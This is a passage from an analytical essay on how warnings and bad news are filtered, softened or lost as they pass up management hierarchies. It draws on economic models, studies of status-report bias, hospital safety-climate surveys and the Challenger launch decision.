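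Managers can be less strict when they know that someone will recheck their decisions. Sah explains that a manager in a polyarchy should demand more of a project than one in a hierarchy, because nobody will review it after him. In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) infer from Sah and Stiglitz's theory that the more superiors a manager has, the more he will pass upward. To deliver 80 percent of warnings over five handoffs, each person would have to pass on about 96 percent of the warnings they receive.

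This prediction assumes that managers share the organization's goals and face no personal consequences for raising a false alarm. The research on fear and futility suggests that many do face such consequences, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky later tested the two views against each other.

Screening also works worst for problems nobody has seen before. Sah conjectures that people are very likely to reject unfamiliar good ideas, because they have no past cases to compare them with and find it hard to explain them to one another. His examples include office-equipment companies that saw no market for photocopying, and two economics journals that rejected the Black-Scholes paper on pricing financial derivatives, though one later accepted it. Managers might reject a warning about a new kind of fault for the same reasons, and five in a row would each have to recognize it.

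### When sender and listener want different things

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, managers make honest mistakes. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled a sender who knows the truth but wants the listener to respond to it differently than she would choose to. Malenko (2023), in *Information flows, organizational structure, and corporate governance*, sets out a simple version. The sender observes a state θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message that nobody can verify and that doesn't itself affect either payoff ("cheap talk"). The listener then takes an action a. Her payoff is −(a − θ)^2, so her best action is θ. The sender's payoff is −(a − (θ + b))^2, so he would prefer θ + b, where b measures how far their interests differ.

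Let θ be the severity of the failing test and a the amount of help and scrutiny that the director sends. The manager wants the fault fixed too, but with a little less scrutiny, so b is −0.1. If the director believed every number he gave her, he would report a severity of 0.5 as 0.4. She would learn to add 0.1, he would subtract 0.2 to compensate, and exact numbers would soon give her no information.

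But the manager can still report honestly in rough categories. Suppose he says "minor" when the severity is below 0.7 and "serious" when it is above. The director responds to each word with the average for its range, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". At a severity of 0.7, the manager would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from the two responses he can get. He prefers the response to "minor" at lower severities and the response to "serious" at higher ones, so he has no reason to lie. The director is right on average but cannot tell a severity of 0.1 from one of 0.6, because the manager calls both "minor".

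The categories get rougher as interests diverge. In this example, up to seven categories can work with a bias of 0.01, but only two can with a bias of 0.1. The line between those two lies at 0.5 plus twice the bias. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches 1, so the manager never has a reason to say "serious" and his words carry no information, which economists call "babbling".

McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, argues that status meetings have become babbling in organizations where "We're on track" no longer means anything. The paper illustrates the argument with well-known corporate failures but doesn't measure anyone's bias. Complete babbling is unavoidable only when the two people want very different things, and an engineer and a vice president usually both want the product to work. But babbling can persist even when their interests are close. If the director ignores whatever the manager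 says, the manager has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words mean nothing, the director is right to ignore them. Malenko adds that people who expect nobody to use their information may not bother to gather it.

The director may do better by letting the manager decide. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the average squared error is about 0.031 when she acts on his two words. If he decides, he is always off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. With a bias of 0.3, he tells her nothing useful, but her error is still slightly lower if she guesses (0.083) than if she lets him decide (0.09). Malenko credits the general result to Wouter Dessein, who showed in 2002 that delegation is better when the conflict of interest is small and worse when it is large.

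The analysis changes when the decision is about timing. Malenko describes work with two co-authors on a bank branch manager who wants to close his branch later than headquarters would like. Because headquarters can't go back and close it earlier, it has good reason to follow his advice when he recommends closing, and communication between them works well. Similarly, when a manager who hoped to keep a failing project alive gives up on it, his superiors should be able to believe him, although they may wish he had done so sooner.

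### From two people to a chain and a network

Suppose the director now reports to a vice president, who makes the decision, and the manager still uses the same two words. When the director hears "serious", he expects a severity of 0.85. A vice president who trusts him would respond with 0.85 to "serious" and 0.35 to "minor". If the director wants 0.2 less intervention than the vice president, he prefers a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so he passes the word on. If he wants 0.3 less, he prefers 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so he says "minor" instead. The vice president knows this, so she stops listening to him.

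In this example, any number of go-betweens with a bias below 0.25 can relay the message without loss, but a single one with a larger bias destroys it. Unlike in a model that multiplies by 0.8 at every handoff, the damage depends on the most biased go-between and not on their number. The example assumes that everyone knows everyone else's bias and uses words consistently. Attila Ambrus and colleagues have analyzed strictly hierarchical chains of this kind more generally.

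The obvious remedy for a biased manager who can block a chain is a path around him. In *Robust Communication on Networks*, Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020) proved that reporting lines allow a sender and a receiver to communicate as well as if they were talking directly, whatever the people in between want, if and only if the two have a direct link or at least two paths that share no intermediary. If every path runs through one manager, he controls everything the receiver learns.

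Sending the same message along several paths and believing the majority can fail. Laclau and colleagues give an example with three paths, each with more than one intermediary. Someone on the first path changes the message, and later someone on the second path changes it to something else. The receiver gets three different versions and cannot tell which is true. A simple majority would work in this example if there were five paths. With fewer, people need to compare what they received over many rounds, partly in group meetings where everyone can see that the others heard the same thing. In their example, this takes 28 rounds and more than a hundred meetings.

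Laclau and colleagues see this as an advantage of matrix organizations, in which an engineer might report to the head of engineering, a project manager and a regional manager at once. They note that in the 1970s companies with this structure were already complaining about endless meetings.

Two separate paths are enough in Laclau and colleagues' theorem, although in the simple model two five-step routes deliver a warning only 55 percent of the time. The theorem allows at most one intermediary to depart from the protocol in each round, and the others expose or correct what he does. That protection disappears if both managers have the same reason to keep quiet. The theorem also guarantees only that the network can reproduce a direct conversation, so an engineer who would not warn the vice president in person won't warn her through two managers either.

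### Filtering for a busy reader

Even managers who want to hide nothing must leave things out, because their superiors have limited time. *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (Gordon, 2022) applies a theory of compression to this problem. The theory centers on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If information passes along a strict chain from X to Y to Z, Z can never contain more information about X than Y does. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality.

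In the earlier example, one project in ten has a problem, so the head begins with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about any given project. A report that passes through one handoff removes 0.33 bits of this on average, and one that passes through five removes only 0.12. A manager near the top cannot recover the lost information by studying the report more carefully. He can recover some of it by asking the engineer, but then the chain is no longer strict.

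A good summary loses detail without losing what matters. Let X be everything the engineer knows, Y what the reader needs to predict, and X̂ the summary. The bottleneck principle recommends the summary that minimizes

I(X; X̂) − β I(Y; X̂)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much relevance is worth compared with brevity. Suppose the engineer has results from 100 tests and the vice president has to decide whether to launch. If the decision depends only on the test that checks for fire, one line about that test contains everything she needs, even though the other 99 results have gone.

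But whoever writes the summary has to know what Y is. The manager in the first example may honestly have thought the director needed to know how many tests were open, not whether anyone understood the cause. The next manager chooses from a report that no longer contains the cause, so he cannot correct the mistake, however well he judges what is relevant.

Gordon suggests using "skip connections" from neural networks, where the output of an early layer also goes straight to a much later one. An organization can do this by attaching the full report to the executive summary, or by having the analyst in the room when her superior presents her work. The executive reads the summary and turns to the full report only if something looks odd. Attaching the report doesn't help if no one opens it, and Gordon supports the idea with an analogy and some mathematics but no data from companies.

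### Sugarcoating and the search for something better

Distorted reports also affect whether an organization looks for a better way of doing things. Christina Fang, Ji-hyun Kim and Frances Milliken studied this in *When Bad News Is Sugarcoated* (2014). Companies often search for alternatives when results fall below a target, and sugarcoating hides the shortfall. This can either hurt or help, as a small example shows.

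Suppose a company cancels any project that scores below 60 in a quarter, and managers add 10 points to every score. One project scores 52, 56, 63 and then 75. Honest reports would have ended it in the first quarter, but sugarcoating keeps it running until it succeeds. Another project scores 55, 52, 50 and 51. Executives see 65, 62, 60 and 61, so the company keeps paying for a failure and never looks for an alternative.

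Sugarcoating helps in this example only because the company was too impatient. It could have saved the first project by setting the limit at 50, and would then have known how both projects were doing. Extra layers make this accidental patience harder to control. If three managers in turn each add 10 points, a project that scores 30 will pass.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky credit the same paper with identifying two main psychological reasons for distortion in hierarchies, fear of being evaluated and a sense of having no control. The sense of having no control may grow with the number of layers. In the earlier example, the engineer valued a fix at 10 and put the total downside of speaking up at 4. Suppose her manager can't fix the fault himself, and the person who can will certainly do so if the warning arrives. If the warning must pass through four more handoffs beyond her manager, each with a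 0.8 chance of success, the chance of a fix is 41 percent and the expected benefit is 4.1, which is barely enough for her to speak up. With five, the benefit falls to 3.3 and she says nothing. Because of the extra layer, the company loses the whole warning at the first handoff, before any manager can soften it.

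## Does a deeper hierarchy pass up less information

The calculations above mostly hold each manager's behavior fixed, so an extra layer only adds one more chance to lose a warning. But managers may behave differently depending on how many people are above them. Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested whether a taller hierarchy makes managers pass more information up, as Sah and Stiglitz's economic theory implies, or less, as organizational psychologists expect. They tested this first in a large company and then in a laboratory.

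### Employee ideas at a consumer-goods company

The company had about 50,000 employees in 66 countries and three main business units. In 2006 it began inviting employees to submit ideas for improving its products and processes, usually in about 50 words on an online form. Software sent each idea to a middle manager, who judged whether it was useful locally and whether it might be useful more widely. The manager and his peers decided what to do with the ideas he judged useful locally. He passed those that might be useful more widely up to senior managers, who evaluated them again. Ideas he judged useful in neither way went no further.

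Reitzig and Maciejovsky analyzed 9,765 ideas. Managers saw some use in about half of the ideas they evaluated and passed about two-thirds of those to a superior, so roughly a third of all ideas moved up. The researchers first estimated how readily each manager passed ideas upward, after accounting for the topic and length of each idea, who submitted it, and how similar the submitter was to the manager. They then compared 110 managers according to how hierarchical their business units were, controlling for the size of the unit and for traits such as the manager's tenure and optimism.

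Managers in more hierarchical units passed fewer ideas up to their superiors. The paper estimates that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number passed up by roughly 10 percent, from about 33 in every hundred ideas to 30. Hierarchy had no visible effect on the same managers' local decisions, which did not go to a superior. This is the most persuasive part of the field study, because managers who were simply harder to please in hierarchical units should have rejected more ideas locally too.

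### What the field study can and cannot separate

The measure of hierarchy combines depth with the number of subdivisions. For each layer of a business unit, Reitzig and Maciejovsky multiplied the number of subdivisions by the layer's rank, counting from the bottom, and added up the results. In their example, a unit with two subdivisions in its upper layer and eight in its lower layer scores 2 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 12. A unit with twelve subdivisions in a single layer would also score 12. Adding a third subdivision to the upper layer in the example raises the score to 14 without making the unit deeper. The 10 percent estimate describes this kind of change, an extra manager at an existing level, so it does not measure the effect of adding a layer.

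A more serious problem is that the study covered only three business units. The hierarchy score and unit size each take one value per unit, so the analysis has three unknowns (two effects and a baseline) and can fit the three unit averages exactly, whatever caused the differences. If one unit sold products that must suit local tastes, for example, its managers might rightly think that few of their ideas would work elsewhere. The analysis would have to attribute this to hierarchy or size, because it includes nothing else that differs only between units. Having 110 managers makes it more certain that the units differ, but doesn't help identify the cause.

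This alternative would also explain why there was no effect on local decisions. Reitzig and Maciejovsky controlled for each idea's topic and argue against several other explanations, including that the units rewarded their managers differently. But they acknowledge they would have liked a better measure of how well each idea fit the company's global business.

Another limitation is that the score describes the unit where the manager normally worked, not the number of people who would review the idea after him. The study therefore tests whether working in a hierarchical unit changes what a manager does at one handoff, rather than the effect of a longer chain of command. The researchers also had only rough indicators of quality, such as word counts, so they could not tell whether the managers were wrong to drop the ideas. And they had to leave out more than half of the 22,958 valid submissions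 because of the language used, missing records, or the lack of any evaluation before the program ended.

### Paying to pass ideas up

The laboratory experiment avoids the problem of the three units because the same people worked under both a shorter and a taller hierarchy. Sixty students played middle managers, with one superior in the shorter hierarchy and two in the taller one. A computer simulated the superiors' decisions. In each round, a student received ten ideas, five of them good, and decided which to pass up. Students initially saw only a rough range for each idea's quality. They had enough money to check the exact quality of six ideas, and they kept whatever they didn't spend. Each superior could afford to check only two. Everyone earned more if the organization accepted good ideas and rejected bad ones.

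After 20 rounds under these rules, the students played 20 more in one of three conditions. The table's last column shows how many more or fewer ideas they passed upward per round when they had two superiors instead of one.

| Condition | Extra cost to the student | What the cost represents | Effect of a second superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | None | The economists' model, with no personal cost | +0.1 |
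| Fine | 400 units for passing up a bad idea | Fear of a superior's criticism | −0.1 |
| Fee | 200 units for every idea passed up, good or bad | Lack of control over what happens to the idea | −2.0 |

Compared with the shared-goals condition, a second superior reduced submissions by 0.235 ideas per round under the fine and by 2.15 under the fee. The reduction under the fee is easily significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the reduction under the fine is not significant at that level.

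The fee represents the time a manager spends answering superiors' questions about an idea, whether or not the idea is good. The simulated superior paid the same fee to pass ideas up to a second superior, so he had little reason to do so. A student under two superiors would therefore often pay 200 units for an idea that went no further. In the earlier inequality, the fee raises e, the effort of speaking up, and the extra layer lowers p, the chance that it leads to anything. The condition recreates futility quite well, but the fee only loosely represents the feeling of having no control.

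Reitzig and Maciejovsky set the costs so that, with either the fine or the fee, students would earn more by passing up fewer ideas in the taller hierarchy. Students responded strongly to this incentive under the fee. The paper does not establish whether managers in real companies face costs of a similar size.

The comparison also does not show that fear matters less than a lack of control. A student who sent only the five good ideas upward would pay 1,000 units in fees but nothing in fines. Students could avoid many fines by checking ideas more carefully, but they could avoid the fee only by keeping quiet. A 400-unit fine also barely imitates the fear of losing a promotion.

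The economists' prediction was most likely to hold in the shared-goals condition, but even there students did not pass up significantly more ideas when they had a second superior. In an earlier pilot, science and engineering undergraduates from an elite college did pass up more, although fines and fees changed their behavior too. Perhaps the benefit of having someone recheck your decisions is obvious only to people with analytical training. If ordinary managers don't compensate by passing up more ideas, each extra handoff will lose some information even if nobody becomes more cautious.

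Both parts of the paper concern ideas, and it's not clear whether the results would be stronger or weaker for bad news. Bad news can reflect on the manager who reports it, so fear should matter more than it did in the experiment. On the other hand, a fault he conceals may be discovered later, while he will probably never have to answer for dropping a good idea.

### Having ideas and choosing among them

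Even if a hierarchy passes up fewer ideas, the ones that get through may be better. *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection* (Keum and See, 2017) tested whether hierarchy makes people worse at coming up with ideas but better at choosing among them.

In an online experiment, 101 adults imagined being a junior manager. Of these, 47 saw an organization chart with a vice president and senior managers above them, and the other 54 saw one with only peers. Participants listed ways to protect the environment, then chose the best five from their own ideas and 20 that supposedly came from coworkers.

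People in the hierarchy came up with 6.7 ideas on average, compared with 7.8 among peers. This difference was significant only after Keum and See accounted for time spent on the task, and they used a one-tailed test, which is less strict than the usual two-tailed test. People in the hierarchy were less attached to their own ideas, taking 63 percent of their final choices from coworkers, compared with 51 percent among peers. Independent raters found their choices slightly more original.

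Keum and See also studied 16 brands at a fashion retailer. Thirteen of its designers rated how much each brand's staff had to refer decisions upward, using a five-point scale and statements such as "I have to ask my boss before I do almost anything." Keum and See compared these ratings with the share of each design's stock that sold. New fashionable items designed months in advance mainly require fresh ideas, while basics mainly require choosing well among past designs. Fashionable items added during the season also mainly require choosing well, because designers can already see what is popular and have to decide what to follow.

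| Type of design | What it mainly requires | Change in share of stock sold per extra point of hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Fashionable, planned months ahead | New ideas | −0.9 percentage points |
| Basic, planned months ahead | Choosing | +3.1 |
| Fashionable, added during the season | Choosing | +9.7 |
| Basic, restocked during the season | Little of either | −0.9 |

The results mostly fit the theory. However, Keum and See expected hierarchy to have no effect on restocked basics, and it had the same small negative effect on them as on new fashionable designs. The evidence that hierarchy improves choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it discourages ideas. More hierarchical brands also had fewer designs that sold less than half their stock in three of the four categories, which supports the argument that managers can be useful filters.

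This evidence is about authority more than depth. All the brands had at least the same three formal layers, and the designers rated how often people needed permission, not how many levels of managers they had. Keum and See say they cannot tell whether their results depend on how deep a hierarchy is or simply on having one.

### What executives and front-line staff report

If information is lost on its way up, people at the top should have a rosier picture than people at the bottom. Hospitals are a good place to check this because researchers can ask both groups the same questions. Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. They counted an answer as "problematic" if it suggested the hospital lacked a good safety culture. Front-line workers' answers were problematic 4.8 percentage points more often than senior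 managers', or 1.4 times as often.

Supervisors gave problematic answers 3.1 points more often than senior managers did, while the gap between supervisors and the front line was only 1.7 points. Most of the difference in perception therefore arises between supervisors and senior managers, although those two groups may also be separated by more levels than supervisors and the front line are.

The following figures come from *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health agency that helped fund the research.

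| Problematic answers | Front line | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, all questions | 17.6% | 12.4% |
| Nurses, all questions | 19.1% | 11.5% |
| Physicians, all questions | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| All staff, fear of blame or punishment | 33.8% | 18.8% |

The gap is large for nurses but almost disappears for physicians. The researchers suggest this is because most physicians who become senior managers still treat patients, while other managers usually give up patient care when they are promoted. If so, a senior manager's view depends less on rank than on whether they still see the work themselves. A vice president who occasionally runs the tests might know more about them than the director below her.

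Not every gap means senior managers lack information. They may report less fear of punishment because they have less to fear, in which case both groups are describing their own situation accurately. About 30 percent of all respondents said they had encountered unsafe care, which is a more factual question, and AHRQ reports that this share varied little between levels.

AHRQ also reports that hospitals with the largest gaps tended to have the worst safety climates. Out-of-touch executives may make hospitals less safe. The pattern could also arise if senior managers give fairly positive answers everywhere, because the gap would then be widest where front-line staff report the most problems.

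There is better evidence that front-line staff know something executives do not. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared survey answers from 91 hospitals with indicators of possible safety failures in patient care. Hospitals whose front-line staff perceived a better safety climate had a lower risk of such events, but senior managers' perceptions did not predict the risk. This may be partly because a hospital has far fewer senior managers than front-line staff, which makes the managers' average answer less reliable.

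Studies elsewhere mostly also find that managers view safety more favorably than frontline staff do. Quach, Kazis and colleagues (2019), in *SAFETY CLIMATE IN NURSING HOMES*, surveyed 1,316 people at 56 homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Senior managers rated their home's overall safety and their interactions with coworkers a third to half of a standard deviation more favorably than care staff did, but only 26 percent of those invited responded. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* reports an adjusted rate of problematic answers of 10.19 percent for physicians and 7.45 percent for managers.

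But *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* found that people higher up do not always have the more positive view. Managers gave slightly fewer problematic answers overall, but on psychological safety, 11.4 percent of their answers were problematic, compared with 7.0 percent for physicians and 6.5 percent for nurses. Managers may have more to lose by speaking up, or they may be more aware that others are holding back.

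All these surveys compare people at different levels of an organization. They support the idea that people at the top often see things differently, but they don't show that adding a layer would widen the gap, because none of them compares organizations with different numbers of levels. A hospital with three layers of management could have as wide a gap as one with six.

### The "iceberg of ignorance"

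Much more dramatic numbers circulate in business writing, often drawn as an iceberg. Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* quotes a version in which top management is aware of 4 percent of an organization's front-line problems, middle management 9 percent, supervisors 74 percent, and employees 100 percent.

Writers usually credit the figure to Sidney Yoshida, a Japanese consultant. A Lean Journey (2019) traces it to a study he presented at the 1989 International Quality Symposium in Mexico City. Leading for Change's *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance* connects it to his work with the car-parts maker Calsonic, but its author says he doesn't know whether the numbers are accurate. The story also changes with retelling. Social Media Today calls the consultant "Yshido" and adds that the iceberg can affect company profits by up to 40 percent.

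The percentages therefore trace back to a conference presentation, possibly about a single company, not to a published study that readers can check. We don't know what Yoshida counted as a problem or how he established who knew about it, so we should not treat the percentages as evidence.

The figure would be hard to interpret even if it were accurate. The share of problems known to front-line employees may be 100 percent simply because Yoshida counted the problems they told him about, which would leave out any they had missed. The percentages also don't measure importance. If a company has 1,000 front-line problems and most are jammed printers or missing tools, its executives may need to know about only 40 of them, provided the other 960 don't include something serious like a fire risk.

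If anything, the numbers suggest an especially large loss between supervisors and middle managers rather than a steady loss at each layer. Supervisors would pass on, or let their managers discover, only about 12 percent of what they know (9 out of 74), while middle managers would pass on 44 percent (4 out of 9).

### Whether depth is the cause

A proper test would need to measure both the layers in many organizations and the information that passes through them. Measures of layers have improved. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used online résumés to estimate the layers of more than 3,100 US public companies. When employees often move from one job to another but rarely back, the method ranks the second job higher. When the moves look lateral, it puts both jobs in the same layer. The average company had ten layers, far more than the four that the French payroll data could distinguish.

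With ten layers of jobs, a warning would need nine handoffs to get from the bottom to the top. If each handoff delivered 80 percent of warnings, as in the earlier example, only 13 percent would arrive. But some warnings may need fewer handoffs, because people don't always report to those who rank above them. A senior engineer, for example, may outrank a junior one without managing her.

Companies with more layers produced more patents, although those patents were not more heavily cited. This does not fit the simple view that depth stifles ideas, but these companies could differ from flatter ones in many other ways. Ewens and Giroud note that they do not observe communication between roles, so their data cannot show whether deeper companies lose more information.

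A deeper hierarchy could plausibly cause more information to be lost, but this has not been established. The better-supported part of the argument doesn't assume that depth changes anyone's behavior. If people hold something back at each handoff, and nobody compensates or goes around the chain, a longer chain will deliver less information. How much less depends on how often people do either, and there is little direct evidence on that. The evidence for the further claim, that extra layers above managers make them less willing to pass information up, comes mainly from three business units and a laboratory experiment involving a fee.

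This makes it risky for a growing company to blame a new layer for every drop in candor. The layer usually arrives with inexperienced managers, unfamiliar colleagues and more work for everyone, any of which could make people quieter, and removing the layer would leave those causes in place. The laboratory results suggest making it easier to pass information up. A director who asks for a two-line warning instead of a ten-page justification reduces the effort of reporting, which is the equivalent of the fee in the laboratory. Telling the manager what came of the warning then gives the manager a reason to think the next one will be worth the trouble.

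## How warnings change in status reports, slides and risk estimates

Short formats make warnings easier to send, but they can also lose a warning that everyone meant to pass on. Many companies rate their projects by traffic light, with green for on track, yellow for at risk and red for in trouble. Suppose a product has twelve parts, and each team honestly rates its part green because it has only a 5 percent chance of missing the deadline. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one part will be late is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. The vice president sees twelve green lights, even though the product is almost as likely to be late as on time.

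Status reports can leave out uncertainty just as easily. Suppose an engineer thinks a repair will probably take six weeks but could take twenty. The form has one box for the completion date, so her manager enters a date six weeks away. The director never hears that the repair could take twenty weeks and plans the launch for week seven.

Readers can also mistake a missing test for a passed one. If a team runs only 17 of its 20 planned tests because some equipment came late, "no failures so far" is true, but it would read the same after 20 passes. The three missing tests may matter most, since tests that need special equipment often check things the others can't.

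### How often managers slant status reports

Researchers have tried hardest to measure these losses in software projects. In *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, Snow and Keil (2002) distinguish between project managers misjudging how a project is going (error) and making it sound better than they think it is (bias). Suppose ten projects are in serious trouble, and their managers recognize eight of them but report only half of those as red, so executives hear about four. Executives would hear about eight if the managers reported every troubled project they recognized, but only five if the managers recognized all ten and still reported half. Snow and Keil's own model also indicates that the gap between true and reported status depends heavily on bias.

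The best-known figure comes from a 2007 paper by Snow, Keil and Wallace. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the paper found that project managers bias 60 percent of their reports and are more than twice as likely to make things look too good as too bad. That would make more than 40 percent of all reports too optimistic and less than 20 percent too pessimistic.

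The article attributes these numbers to a review of the records of 56 software project managers. But Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, write that the same research grew out of a simulation model, based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and that the 60 percent applies to high-risk projects. They add that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. The 60 percent is therefore better treated as an estimate for high-risk projects than as a count of slanted reports.

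MIT Sloan Management Review also suggests that pessimists write the most accurate reports, because their pessimism offsets their mistakes in judging the project. If so, honest mistakes lean toward optimism too, and a company's reports could consistently make projects look better than they are even if managers never slanted them.

In 2009, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith published a survey of 561 project managers. Those who slanted their reports optimistically produced lower-quality reports, which were associated with worse projects. Managers slanted more when they distrusted the executive in charge, and optimistic slanting in particular rose with the executive's power over their careers. Thirty-five years earlier, Roberts and O'Reilly had found only weak support for the effect of a superior's influence. Another survey, of about 250 people on state government projects, linked misreporting to career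 ambition, a link O'Reilly had also doubted. Both newer surveys rely on people admitting that they misreport, but they make career concerns harder to dismiss.

*Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 people who had worked on government systems, found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important or had too few controls. Executives presumably most want accurate reports on the large and important ones.

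### Deciding that someone should report

Fear is only one reason a problem goes unreported. Smith and Keil's model of reluctance to report problems, adapted from research on whistleblowing, divides the decision into steps. Someone who notices a problem must first judge that it deserves a report, then feel responsible for making one, and then be willing to do it. An engineer who assumes the test lead will mention a failure doesn't feel responsible for reporting it, and so stays silent without being afraid of anyone.

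*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) tested an early version of these steps with an experiment about a troubled project. It varied how much harm would follow if the participant kept quiet and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. Again, people who thought the bad news should be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, though only to someone inside the organization. But seeing the project as riskier did not make them more likely to think the news should be reported. And those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the reverse of the original result. The steps are a useful list of where a warning can stop, but the evidence that each one leads to the next is weak.

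A later experiment, described in MIT Sloan Management Review, examined the role of blame, which the experiment with false test scores had not. People were less likely to report a potential problem if they believed it was their own fault or that there was still time to fix it. It is easy to believe in good faith that there is still time, but this belief means that executives tend to hear about a problem only when it is too late for cheap remedies.

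### Reports that contain the warning but hide it

Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying nine software projects in one American state and interviewed 95 people. A state oversight board could cut off a project's funding. When the researchers chose the projects, the board rated eight of them green and one yellow. They found some misreporting on eight of the nine, including at least seven rated green. The ratings may still have been right, since the misreporting ranged from unhelpful answers to disguised spending. Much of what the teams wrote was accurate or close to it.

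| What the team knew | What it reported | What a busy reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training could not finish by the deadline | The full training schedule, not marked as a risk | The deadline still holds |
| New releases lacked promised features | A release on every due date | The project is on schedule |
| Contractors cost more than planned | Costs at the budgeted rate of $60 an hour | Spending is on plan |
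| About $150,000 of work was unfinished | A completed project, with the rest moved to later phases | The work is done |

In the first case, anyone who added up the training hours could have seen that the date was impossible. The supervisor told the interviewers, "It's there in black and white," but admitted that he had not marked the date as a risk. He could later say that he had reported the problem, much like the engineer who suggested another look at the test results "at some point".

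These teams did this knowingly, but many did not see it as hiding a problem. They saw the monthly reports as a chore that didn't help their projects, and the board's questions as unfair. The auditors took the thin reports for incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made the teams more evasive. In one meeting, an auditor asked whether a project had a schedule for the next counties. The project manager knew the order but not the dates, so he said no. Soon the head of his agency heard that the project had no schedule at all.

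The team on the one project without misreporting had met with the auditors and agreed on what its reports should contain. This is a single case, but it may help explain why weak controls were associated with more bias in one survey, while close scrutiny led to evasion among these projects. Controls probably help more when the people writing the reports know what the controls are for.

Senior managers may ignore a warning even when it is clear, which Keil (1998) calls the "deaf effect". For *Blowing the Whistle*, he interviewed 42 auditors of software projects, several of whom had warned senior managers and been ignored. One auditor suspected that executives doubted her team's warning because the head of information systems and the project manager were telling them something more reassuring. People at the top often receive several accounts of the same project and may find the pleasant one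 easier to believe.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, followed the warning about this joint through several levels. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, reported to Thiokol's managers, who dealt with booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The shuttle program's manager in Houston and the head of space flight in Washington ranked above the Marshall managers.

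Engineers had seen O-ring damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice president that a joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In its slides for a briefing at NASA headquarters the next month, Thiokol listed the lack of a good backup seal as the most critical concern but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. By then Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters because of the O-rings, and it waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Commission found that the two senior managers above Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

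The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. They had seen gas leak past an O-ring on that flight, but also on one at 75°F, so the NASA managers could reply that temperature made no clear difference. The discussion covered only flights with damage. The undamaged flights seemed to have nothing to report, but the pattern was visible only when they were included. When the Commission added them, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

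Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation not to launch below 53°F, and Thiokol asked for a break. During the break, a senior Thiokol manager told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. In the page they faxed to NASA, they stated that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, but they called the temperature data "not conclusive" and recommended launching. A few hours earlier, Thiokol had treated the lack of data below 53°F as a reason to wait. Marshall's managers considered the matter settled at their level and did not mention the dispute to the program manager in Houston or the head of space flight.

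The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found a similar gap in NASA's risk estimates. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while their managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

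Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was 22 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 0.025 percent if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

NASA's managers may have started from what they needed to be true and never asked for the engineers' estimate, so it isn't clear that anyone softened that estimate on its way up. Feynman quoted a NASA document that called the probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the shuttle carried people, and he wondered whether the writer meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

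### Vaughan's rival account

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the disaster less to silence than to a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". The boosters' designers had expected no O-ring erosion. When it appeared, engineers and managers studied it together, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and flew again. They took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable, so they compared new damage with the last flight's damage instead of with the original design. They recorded these judgments and presented them at formal reviews before launches. On Vaughan's account, the engineers' objection the night before the launch failed partly because it contradicted risk assessments they had supported, and because they could not back it with the kind of data NASA normally demanded.

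The Commission, on the other hand, thought it highly unlikely that the top decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The August 1985 briefing is evidence against this, because headquarters learned about the bad joint then and kept flying. But headquarters did not learn that Thiokol's engineers opposed this particular launch, which was new information from the people best placed to judge. Vaughan's explanation seems better for the years before the accident, and the Commission's for the last twelve hours.

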